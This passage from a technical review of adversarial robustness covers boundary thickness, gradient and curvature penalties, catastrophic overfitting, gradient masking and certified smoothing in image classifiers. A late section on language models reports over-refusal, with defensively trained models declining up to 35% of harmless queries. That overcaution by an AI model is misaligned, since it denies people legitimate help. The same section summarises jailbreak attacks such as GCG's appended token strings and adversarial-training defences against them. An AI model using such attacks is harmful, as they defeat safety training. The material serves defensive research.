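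Here g is the probability of the image's predicted class minus that of the adversarial example's class. They mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75. If β = 1 and the segment ends at the nearest boundary point, the formula gives the distance to the boundary.

Yang and colleagues measured boundary thickness for several architectures on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, had the thickest boundaries, followed by networks with ordinary weight decay and then those without it. Accuracy on corrupted images followed the same order. They also trained ResNet-18 networks adversarially, varying one of five settings at a time, including cutout, and found that robust accuracy rose with thickness. The average boundary distance did not distinguish the more robust of these networks from the less robust, though Yang and colleagues could only approximate this distance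 along the direction of an attack.

Much of this pattern could come from the scale of the scores. Weight decay keeps the weights small, and mixup trains a network to be less certain between examples. Both would make the boundary thicker even if it stayed in the same place. Thickness also fell whenever Yang and colleagues lowered the learning rate, which is when a network usually becomes more confident on its training data.

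Networks with thick boundaries were still highly vulnerable to attack. A network trained with mixup kept only 2.0% accuracy under a 20-step attack with the usual budget of 8/255. A variant of mixup that sometimes blends an image with pure noise, labelled as an eleventh class, thickened the boundary further and raised accuracy to 11.7%.

One of their toy experiments shows why a simple boundary can be fragile. They arranged points from two classes in the 81 squares of a chessboard and moved each square slightly up or down in a third dimension. For very small shifts, the network learned the chessboard pattern. Once the shifts were large enough, it switched abruptly to a boundary that ran through the narrow gap in the third dimension. This boundary was simpler but much closer to the data. The result agrees with the sketch by Mądry and colleagues, in which the robust boundary must wind between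 the points.

### Ordinary augmentation and the slope of the scores

LeJeune, Balestriero and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Rugosity Regularization via Data Augmentation*, asked whether ordinary augmentation makes the function a network computes less bent. Second derivatives are no guide here, because those of a ReLU network's class scores are zero almost everywhere. Rugosity instead compares the slope A(x) at an image with the slope a short step away:

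‖A(x + εu) − A(x)‖ / ε

where u is a direction in which natural images vary. The measure averages the square of this over images and directions. LeJeune and colleagues proved that the loss on augmented data is at most the ordinary loss plus several terms, one of them close to rugosity. An upper bound of this kind does not force rugosity down, so they measured it in networks trained with and without random shifts of up to four pixels and horizontal flips. The table gives squared rugosity and the Jacobian norm (the average size of the slope itself), both on test images.

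| Network and dataset | Squared rugosity, without → with augmentation | Jacobian norm, without → with augmentation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, MNIST | 0.20 → 0.016 | 23.7 → 17.8 |
| ResNet, SVHN | 0.09 → 0.01 | 47.8 → 56.5 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.50 → 0.12 | 105.4 → 107.8 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.036 → 0.074 | 33.2 → 6.8 |
| Convolutional network, SVHN | 0.022 → 0.019 | 63.3 → 103.2 |
| Convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.10 → 0.11 | 102 → 138 |

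In the ResNets, augmentation sharply reduced rugosity, even on SVHN and CIFAR-10, where the slope rose slightly. A change in the scale of the scores cannot explain this, because smaller scores would have lowered both measures. A network can therefore bend less around the data without having a smaller gradient. The three-link explanation, by contrast, attributes the smoothing to a penalty on the gradient. However, the slope measured here is that of the class scores, while MaxUp penalizes the gradient of the loss.

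The plain convolutional networks showed no such pattern. Their rugosity was almost zero on the training images, with or without augmentation, but much higher on test images, so measurements on training images alone made the networks look smoother than they were. Lower rugosity also did not explain why augmentation improved accuracy, since penalising rugosity directly did not improve accuracy on test images.

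### Roughness and the choice of augmentation

Random sampling gives the cheapest measure of smoothness, but its results depend on where one samples. In an early version, Eghbal-zadeh, Koutini and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation*, drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each image and recorded the share that kept the image's label. Higher values mean a smoother boundary. They compared mixup with classical augmentation, meaning crops, flips, rotations and colour changes. These are the averages for CIFAR-10 networks that altered 90% of their training images:

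| | Training images, distance 2 | Training images, distance 4 | Test images, distance 2 | Test images, distance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| Classical augmentation | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

Mixup was the method most vulnerable to attack, yet its networks were smoother in three of the four columns. The smoothness order matched the robustness order only for test images at distance 2, where the gap was just 0.03. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues concluded that smoothness around unseen images goes with robustness, but their test-image results at the larger distance suggest the opposite.

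In the larger follow-up, *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with several augmentations, each at ten probabilities, with three runs at each probability. They measured the roughness of the decision function on test images and the error rate under a 100-step PGD attack. As another possible cause of vulnerability, they proposed that some altered images resemble images containing "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people. The last column gives the share of altered CIFAR-10 images whose nearest neighbour was an image containing such features.

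| Augmentation used alone | Roughness | Error under attack | Nearest neighbour has non-robust features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Low | Low | 13% |
| Mixup | High | High | 53% |
| CutMix | High | High | 54% |
| Cutout | Medium | High | 28% |
| Images from a generative model | Medium | Low | 39% |
| Manifold mixup (blends internal activations) | Medium | Medium | – |

Roughness and vulnerability mostly rise together, and Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues describe the correlation as high. But cutout and generated images have the same roughness rank and opposite ranks under attack. Ranking the methods by their resemblance to non-robust features matches their order of vulnerability about as well as ranking them by roughness, though it reverses the order of cutout and generated images. A correlation across six methods is not enough to show which property matters, or whether a third one drives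 both.

At a distance of 0.1, only about 0.3% to 1% of random points around CIFAR-10 test images changed label, while attacks of the same length raised the error rate to roughly 50% or more. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step of length 0.1 typically moves an image only about 0.002 towards a flat boundary. Roughness at that distance therefore seems to depend mainly on how many images already lie almost on the boundary, and it would be the same for a flat boundary and a gently curved one.

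Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and manifold mixup, used alone, made networks clearly easier to attack than no augmentation did, and that cutout made them slightly easier to attack. All four methods helped when combined with classical augmentation. The cutout result is most relevant to the poisoning defence by Borgnia and colleagues, who trained on the worst of four cutouts. Cutout did better in the adversarially trained networks of Yang and colleagues, where it thickened the boundary and narrowed the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both applied cutout at random, so neither study shows how choosing the worst copy would affect the boundary.

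## Replacing worst-case examples with an explicit penalty

The direct test of the hidden-penalty explanation is to train on ordinary examples with an explicit gradient penalty and measure how much of the robustness from adversarial training this recovers. In early attempts, the gradient-penalised networks of Helland and VanHoudnos were less robust than adversarially trained ones, and Finlay and Oberman wrote in 2019 that no earlier gradient penalty had competed with multi-step adversarial training. They described their own penalty, which estimated the gradient's size from finite differences, as competitive, and used it to train an ImageNet network in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The most informative test came five years later, with a larger network and a stronger attack.

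### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained a vision transformer called Swin-B to minimise

0.8 · L(x) + 1.2 · ε‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

with ε = 4/255. The second term is the first-order penalty for an ℓ∞ adversary. Relative to the loss, it has 1.5 times the weight that the Taylor expansion gives it. The network trained on ordinary images with the usual random augmentation and never on adversarial examples. For comparison, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin-B adversarially with three PGD steps, also from a pre-trained network. They tested robustness with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

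| | Ordinary training | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 84.2% | 77.8% | 77.2% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 | 0% | 72.0% | 72.5% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 2/255 | 0% | 66.2% | 67.4% |
| Robust accuracy, ε = 4/255 | 0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |
| Seconds per batch | 0.75 | 1.85 | 2.94 |

At the full budget, the penalty achieved 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63% of the computation. The two methods nearly tied at smaller budgets, but this may make the penalty look better than it is, because a network trained adversarially for those budgets might have done better. Making the penalty heavier raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

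The penalty also did well on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255, with 39.6% robust accuracy compared with 42.1% for adversarial training. But 42.1% is low for adversarial training. Pan reached 50.5% under AutoAttack with a similar ResNet-18 and single-step training, so the comparison probably overstates how close the penalty comes to good adversarial training.

### The need for smooth activations

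Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found a likely reason for the earlier failures. They took a pre-trained ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with GeLU or SiLU (two smooth activations of similar shape), and fine-tuned it briefly. They then trained each version with both methods on ImageNet.

| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
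| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

With smooth activations, the penalty again gave about 92% of the robustness of adversarial training. With ReLUs, it ruined the network's accuracy even on clean images, which suggests that the optimisation failed. Reducing the penalty depends on how the input gradient changes with the weights, but in a ReLU network the derivative of the penalty omits the jumps in the input gradient where a unit switches on or off. Poor results from penalised ReLU networks are therefore weak evidence against the theory. Smooth networks could also fail if the learning rate started too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes.

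### Penalties on curvature

At the clean images, the loss gradient has an average length of 0.31 in both robust Swin networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training, and the curvature of the loss is nearly the same in the two. Along the path from an image to an adversarial example, however, the gradient and the curvature rise more in the penalised network. Its loss also departs more from a straight line between random points within the budget, with an average squared error 2.3 times as large. One would expect this weakness from a penalty that acts only at the image.

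A quadratic approximation shows how much curvature can matter. Suppose the loss must rise by c before the network makes a mistake, and that it has slope g and curvature ν along the attack direction. The adversary then needs a step of length r, where

gr + ½νr² = c

With c = 1 and g = 1, the adversary needs a step of length 1 if the curvature is zero, but only 0.5 if the curvature is 4. If the curvature is 8, a step of 0.5 is enough even when the gradient at the image is zero.

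Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, proved bounds based on this approximation and proposed a penalty called CURE. It adds to the loss a multiple of

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²

where z is a unit vector in the FGSM direction and h is a fixed step length. The term is zero if the gradient stays the same along the step, however large that gradient is. They chose this direction because the loss tends to curve most sharply along its gradient.

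After 20 epochs of fine-tuning with CURE on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 kept 36.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training. A WideResNet kept 41.4%, compared with 45.8%. Penalizing curvature alone therefore achieved 83% to 90% of adversarial training's accuracy under attack. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues could not test with AutoAttack, which appeared in 2020.

Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalised the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere in the ball:

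γ(x) = max over allowed δ of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)|

No allowed change δ can raise the loss by more than |δ·∇ₓL(x)| + γ(x). They therefore minimised

L(x) + λγ(x) + μ|δ\*·∇ₓL(x)|

where δ\* is the change at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ set the weights of the two penalties. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained this way kept 47.0% accuracy, against 39.7% for adversarial training, and trained in 7 hours instead of 36. The advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods kept only about 6% and local linearisation had much lower clean accuracy.

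Local linearisation only partly replaces worst-case examples, because every update still requires a gradient search for δ\*. This is the point where the loss is least linear, rather than where it is highest. Two search steps were enough on ImageNet at 4/255, while the adversarial training in the comparison used thirty.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training relies on the loss being close to linear throughout the ball. Catastrophic overfitting, the sudden collapse that sometimes ends this training, happens when that assumption fails.

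In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as its robustness collapsed. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the input gradients at an image and at a random point in the ball around it. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, so the gradient at the image gave almost no information about the slope a short distance away.

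Training had lowered the FGSM loss by bending the loss surface, so that the single step landed where the loss was low while it stayed high at nearby points. The first-order account cannot describe this outcome because it treats the FGSM loss and the worst-case loss as the same quantity. *SORA* (2026), a later method, also describes the single step as overshooting where the loss curves sharply, so it adapts the step size to the estimated curvature.

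Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, so it does not require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector that amplified pixel noise, so tiny changes to the image switched many ReLUs on or off. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

They also revised the earlier explanation of why a random starting point helps. A random start mainly shortens the average change to the image, which keeps the change within the region where the linear approximation is more accurate. With early stopping at a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM with its step cut to 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.6% with a random start. At a budget of 10/255, robust accuracy with a random start fell to zero.

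More search steps also help adversarial training, but two may not be enough. In Qin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training with one or two steps ended at 0% accuracy under their strongest attack, while four steps gave 45.9% and sixteen gave 46.1%. Penalising γ(x) with only two search steps gave 44.5%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, GradAlign, penalises one minus the gradient alignment. They compared it with other penalties by adding each to FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and testing the networks with a 50-step attack:

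| Training method | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + squared gradient norm | 46.7% | 13.6% |
| FGSM + CURE | 47.3% | 25.4% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 47.6% | 28.9% |
| Ten-step PGD | 50.0% | 33.2% |

All three penalties prevented the collapse at the smaller budget. At the larger one, the gradient-norm penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points over five runs, while CURE and GradAlign remained stable. This fits the diagnosis, since both act directly on how the gradient changes within the ball.

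Without FGSM, however, GradAlign hardly improved robustness. The cosine ignores the gradient's length, so the loss can be linear and still steep. Linearity makes the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss accurate, but robustness also requires that estimate to be small. The penalty on γ(x) can work without adversarial training because γ(x) depends on the size of the error as well as on direction. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues proved that a small γ(x) also limits the slope if the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability and a quadratic approximation holds.

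Later work complicates the link between nonlinearity and collapse. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) found in a simple network that high local linearity might be enough to prevent collapse but is not necessary. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) attributes collapse to gradients concentrated in a few coordinates and prevents it by changing the norm of the attack.

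Pan looked at the weights instead. On a straight path from the running average of the weights to the collapsed weights, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the network back to the robust weights. However, resetting the weights to their average does not work for plain FGSM training. Pan's method also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and altered images, so it still depends on a form of smoothing.

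### Whether small gradients only hide the weakness

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples but its gradients don't point towards them. Gradient-based attacks then make the network look more robust than it is. For example, Pan's collapsed network kept 86% accuracy under a three-step attack, but a ten-step attack destroyed its accuracy. Gradient penalties may also cause masking, because they shrink the gradients that these attacks follow. In the earlier logistic example, larger weights made the gradient almost vanish without moving the boundary.

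Low confidence is not evidence of masking. *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* (Wen, Li and Jia, 2020) found that stronger adversarial training also pushed the gaps between class scores towards zero. The distance to the boundary is roughly the score gap divided by the slope of the gap, so the distance can grow if the slope shrinks faster than the gap.

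The tests by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues make masking an unlikely explanation for their ImageNet result:

- **Attacks of different kinds.** AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradients. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason why masking is unlikely to inflate AutoAttack results. Another of its attacks searches for the nearest boundary, which does not move when all the class scores grow or shrink together.
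- **More steps.** Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points.
- **Borrowed adversarial examples.** Examples made against the adversarially trained network left the penalised network with 63.6% accuracy, while a direct 100-step attack left it with 54%. If its gradients had been hiding weaknesses, the borrowed examples might have done more damage than the direct attack.
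- **Larger budgets.** Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew, as it should when an attack can change the image almost without limit.

The evidence for CURE is less complete. Its WideResNet kept 44.5% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, compared with 41.1% under 100-step PGD, which is evidence against gradient masking. But when Qin and colleagues attacked a published CURE network separately towards each wrong class, its accuracy fell to 37.6%. The original tests probably overestimated its robustness, though most of it was real. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's robust accuracy at 8/255 from 47.6% to 44.5%, a drop similar to that for other adversarially trained networks.

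A certificate proves that no change to an input below a given size alters the label, which a failed attack cannot prove. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, tried to obtain certificates by applying Bishop's result in reverse, replacing Gaussian noise with a gradient penalty. Their certificates assume that the penalised network equals another network's average output over noisy inputs, which training achieves only approximately. On ImageNet they also added noise to half the training images, so the penalty did not fully replace augmentation. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) takes a stricter approach and penalises a provable upper bound on the whole network's curvature.

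### How much of the robustness the penalty explains

The ImageNet result is good evidence that a gradient penalty can produce most of the robustness of adversarial training. Robust accuracy also measures distance to the decision boundary, so the result shows that the penalty moved the boundary away from the data. After ordinary training, the boundary lay within 1/255 of essentially every test image in the maximum norm. After training with the penalty, AutoAttack could not find it within 4/255 of about half of them. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss but not of the boundary, so their experiment does not show whether the boundary also became flatter.

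The result also does not prove that adversarial training works mainly through the gradient's size. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradients of its class scores with the edges of objects in the image, without penalising the size of those gradients. It reached 35.0% robust accuracy, more than 60% of what adversarial training achieved. Different constraints on the gradient can therefore produce substantial robustness, and the success of one does not show how another method works.

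The average penalty also hides large differences between images. Li and Spratling (2025) point out in *Robust shortcut and disordered robustness* that the total can fall while the gradients at some examples grow. In their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, an attack within the budget succeeded on about 20% of the training images, while about half withstood attacks with twice the budget. An explicit penalty on that total allows the same imbalance.

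These experiments are weaker support for MaxUp, because its hidden penalty is much smaller. If the noise has standard deviation ε per value, the explicit penalty on the Swin network can be more than 500 times as strong as the first-order penalty from the worst of four noisy copies of an ImageNet image with 150,528 values.

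## Tests against adversarial examples

The MaxUp paper has only one test against adversarial examples. Most of its other tests measured accuracy on unaltered data, which doesn't show whether a network resists adversarial examples. On ImageNet, Gong and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.6% with CutMix alone to 78.9% by training on whichever of four CutMix copies had the highest loss. That is a gain of 150 of the 50,000 validation images, and the comparison is not quite even, because they fine-tuned an already trained network for 20 epochs and compared it with a published CutMix score. Their CIFAR-10 results are better evidence because they average five runs with and without MaxUp. A ResNet-110 rose from 94.8% to 95.4%, and a WideResNet from 96.9% to 97.2%.

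### Certificates from noisy votes

That test uses randomised smoothing, the method mentioned earlier in which a network classifies an image by a vote over many copies with Gaussian noise. An adversary can move the centre of the cloud of noisy copies but cannot choose the noise, and a short move leaves most of the cloud where it was. If the winning class has probability p under noise of standard deviation σ, no change shorter than

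σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

in Euclidean length can alter the outcome, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. Since p has to be estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

Gong and colleagues trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 with MaxUp and Gaussian noise. They compared these networks with ones trained by two earlier methods, Cohen and colleagues' training on single noisy copies and Salman and colleagues' adversarial training with PGD. The table gives the share of test images that were both labeled correctly and certified at each radius.

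| Radius | Single noisy copy | PGD | MaxUp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 74% | 74% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| 0.75 | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 23% | 38% | 40% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 29% | 31% |
| 2.0 | 10% | 19% | 22% |
| 2.75 | 4% | 12% | 15% |

MaxUp clearly beats ordinary noise augmentation here and matches or slightly beats PGD. The figures somewhat overstate every method's performance, because each column reports the best network for each radius separately. The search for the best MaxUp network also allowed up to 150 copies per image, far more than the four used on ImageNet.

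This result is consistent with the weakness of sampling. The worst of four random copies moves only about 2% as far along the gradient as an optimised change of the same length, but a certificate requires only that the network be accurate under random noise, which MaxUp with Gaussian noise trains it to be. The vote then converts resistance to random changes into resistance to all short ones, so the guarantee does not hold for the network without the vote.

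### Random changes and optimised ones

What happens without the vote is clear from a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, which compares 229 networks trained in different ways. It doesn't include MaxUp, but it includes a close relative based on conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR training draws many random changes within the budget and trains on the average of the highest losses, whereas MaxUp keeps only the single highest. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

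| Training | Clean accuracy | Correct under random changes | 20-step PGD | C&W attack | AutoAttack | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 97.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| One random change | 94.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 3 |
| Worst random changes (CVaR) | 89.9% | 98.7% | 33.5% | 0% | 0% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 99.6% | 49.5% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 30 |
| TRADES | 83.3% | 99.6% | 53.2% | 50.8% | 49.0% | 25 |

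The column for random changes counts only images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. The ordinary network still classifies them correctly after 97.6% of random changes, but an optimised change of about the same size always makes it misclassify them. Adding random changes to training hardly improves accuracy under attack. CVaR training takes twice as much computation as PGD training, and its accuracy under attack is also zero.

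The 33.5% in the CVaR row is probably due to gradient masking. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, while the C&W attack follows the difference between class scores. If training had flattened the loss around each image but left the boundary close by, PGD would have little gradient to follow and C&W would still succeed. *PRBench* does not test this explanation, but the gap between the two attacks is hard to explain if training had moved the boundary away from the images.

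Training on adversarial examples does protect against random changes. When random changes grow to about three times the training budget, the PGD network still withstands 96.6% of them, compared with 82.3% for the network trained on random changes and 78.6% for the CVaR network. Training that targets random changes can slightly reduce resistance to adversarial examples, even when the search uses gradients. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) reweights adversarial examples to improve resistance to random changes, and reports slightly lower accuracy under PGD and C&W than unweighted adversarial training.

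### Rotations and shifts

Sampling works much better when the change to the image has few parameters. A rotation combined with a shift has only three: an angle, a horizontal distance and a vertical distance. Engstrom and colleagues could therefore test every combination of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in total. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) used a finer grid of 7,500 combinations in some of its experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly further, so the coarse grid comes close to the true worst case. A grid over the pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would have more than 10⁹²⁴ points, even with only two values for each of the 3,072 coordinates.

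Gradient search does badly on rotations because the loss has many low local peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search stops at one of them. On handwritten digits, the loss also has large flat areas with no slope to follow.

Ten random tries avoid these traps but only roughly approximate the full grid. If 20% of all combinations fool the network on an image, ten draws have an 89% chance of including at least one of them, but if only 1% do, the chance is about 10%. A CIFAR-10 network trained with random rotations and shifts had 79.9% accuracy against ten tries and 58.9% against the full grid. Worst-of-ten training still worked well, presumably because it draws ten new combinations each time it returns to an image.

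Engstrom and colleagues also added a vote over random rotations and shifts at test time, a method similar to randomised smoothing. Added to worst-of-ten training, the vote raised accuracy under the grid attack from about 70% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 50–53% to 56% on ImageNet.

These gains can occur without a smoother boundary in pixel space. To first order, training against rotations and shifts limits the slope of the loss in three directions around each image and does not constrain it in the other 3,069. The experimental results are consistent with this. Robustness to pixel changes gave no robustness to rotation, and attacks that combined pixel changes with rotation did roughly as much damage as the sum of the two separate attacks.

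### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Adversarial training has its own overfitting problem. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows a typical run, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, then declines for the rest of training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The gap can be large by the end of training. The PGD network in *PRBench* had a robust accuracy of about 74% on its training images and 49% on test images.

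Researchers call this robust overfitting. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it much milder at a budget of 2/255 than at the usual 8/255, and lists data augmentation among the established remedies. Augmentation probably helps because it gives the network new points at which it has to be robust, so it can't just memorise a safe region around each training image. Yang and colleagues found a narrower gap between training and test robustness with cutout, which is consistent with this explanation.

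*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* uses an alternative to augmentation, avoiding robust overfitting by changing the attack used in training. Its attack searches for the change to the input that most raises a wrong class's score above the correct one, instead of the change with the highest loss. The final network is then about as robust as the best one during training. Robust overfitting may therefore come partly from using the loss as a stand-in for errors, and not only from a shortage of data.

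Robust networks still lose a good deal of clean accuracy. The best ResNet-18 in *PRBench* has 49.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 81.5% clean accuracy, which is 13 points lower than with ordinary training. Larger networks do better, and the most robust WideResNet-28-10 in Sun's curvature measurements reached 67.7% robust accuracy. On ImageNet, at the smaller budget of 4/255, the adversarially trained Swin-B described earlier reached 56.1% robust accuracy and lost seven points of clean accuracy.

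### Worst-case changes inside language models

Words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. But a language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and an adversary can alter those numbers by gradient steps. The first methods of this kind aimed to improve accuracy. FreeLB, by Zhu and colleagues (2020), took several gradient steps on the embeddings during fine-tuning. SMART, by Jiang and colleagues (2019), penalised the largest change in the model's output within a small ball around the embeddings, much as TRADES does for images. Jiang and colleagues explicitly presented it as a way to make the model smoother. Gong and colleagues tried a sampled version, in which they zeroed the embeddings of randomly chosen words in two separate draws and trained on the worse result. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) fell from 55.0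 to 54.3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text.

More recent work tries to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, describe the standard method, continuous adversarial training (CAT):

1. Take a harmful request, a harmful answer and a safe answer.
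2. Use PGD to change each token's embedding, by a length of at most ε, so that the harmful answer becomes as likely as possible.
3. With the change in place, update the weights to favour the safe answer.
4. Train on ordinary questions and answers as well, so that the model stays useful.

The altered embeddings usually match no real words, whereas a jailbreak consists of real words, so it isn't obvious why this should work. Fu and Wang analyse a simplified transformer that learns linear regression from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes some of those examples. Apart from a constant, the bound is proportional to

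(σ₁⁴ + … + σ_d⁴) / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, meaning the factors by which it stretches inputs in different directions. If the singular values stay the same, a larger ε in training lowers the bound. This makes the transfer from embeddings to inputs plausible, but an upper bound for a linear model is modest evidence about a chatbot.

In experiments on six language models, CAT reduced the success of most attacks but made the models' answers much worse. On Mistral-7B, the GCG attack, which appends an optimised string of tokens to the request, succeeded 74.6% of the time before CAT and 7.4% after it. The model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary instructions fell from 91% to 16%. Across the six models, the win rate fell by 14 to 75 percentage points.

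Fu and Wang then added a penalty on the variance of the singular values. On Vicuna-7B, the win rate recovered from 37% to 65%, while GCG's success rose from 12.6% to 16.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the win rate dropped further, from 46% to 30%. They also weighted the adversarial loss at 0.1 instead of plain CAT's 0.5, which could by itself preserve more of the model's usefulness. Changing the strength of the penalty fivefold had no consistent effect, so the evidence that the singular values matter is weak.

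A model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give figures for both. Their method replaces the average of the adversarial losses with

τ · log(mean of exp(L/τ))

which is close to the average when τ is large and close to the maximum when τ is small. It resembles a soft version of MaxUp, except that it picks out the hardest training examples rather than the hardest copy of each one. They added this reweighting to CAT and to two variants: CAPO, which needs no ordinary questions, and MixAT, which also trains on reworded prompts. Where they tried two versions of the reweighting, the table shows the one with the lower attack success.

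| Model | Extra training | Average attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 85.6% | 100% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO | 22.6% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | CAPO, reweighted | 12.1% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | MixAT, reweighted | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 5.0% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 6.3% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT, reweighted | 0% | 65% |
| Llama-3-8B | MixAT, reweighted | 1.3% | 100% |

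The 0% for reweighted CAT on Llama-3-8B looks much less impressive given that the model no longer answers 35% of harmless queries. A model that refused everything would have perfect robustness by this measure, just as a classifier that gives every input the same label has no boundary to attack. The MixAT rows suggest that training can avoid these excess refusals. But the test set has only 40 harmful requests, and an attack with a true success rate of 7% would fail on all 40 about one time in twenty.

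Across models, refusal is not a reliable sign of robustness. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often they refused harmless prompts and how often they complied with harmful ones. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. The models differ in many ways, so the result doesn't rule out a trade-off when adjusting a single model's training.

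Latent adversarial training alters the model's internal activations instead of its embeddings. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), earlier versions used about 150,000 harmless and up to 4,500 harmful examples, while its version trains on 66 statements about personality traits in five to ten minutes. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) also aims to reduce the computation needed, by searching for attacks on a smaller stand-in for the model and updating only a small set of weights.

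Tests in this literature seldom measure smoothness. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, evaluates its models on jailbreak robustness, over-refusal and general usefulness, and describes this as the usual practice. Fu and Wang come closest with the singular values of the embedding matrix, but equal values mean only that the matrix stretches all directions by the same factor, which could be large. The success of these methods is therefore not yet evidence that smoother boundaries protect language models.

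### Rival explanations of the gains

Augmentation could help for reasons that have little to do with smoothness. In *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) studied three such reasons for ordinary augmentation, mostly with ResNet-18 networks on a larger dataset related to CIFAR-10.

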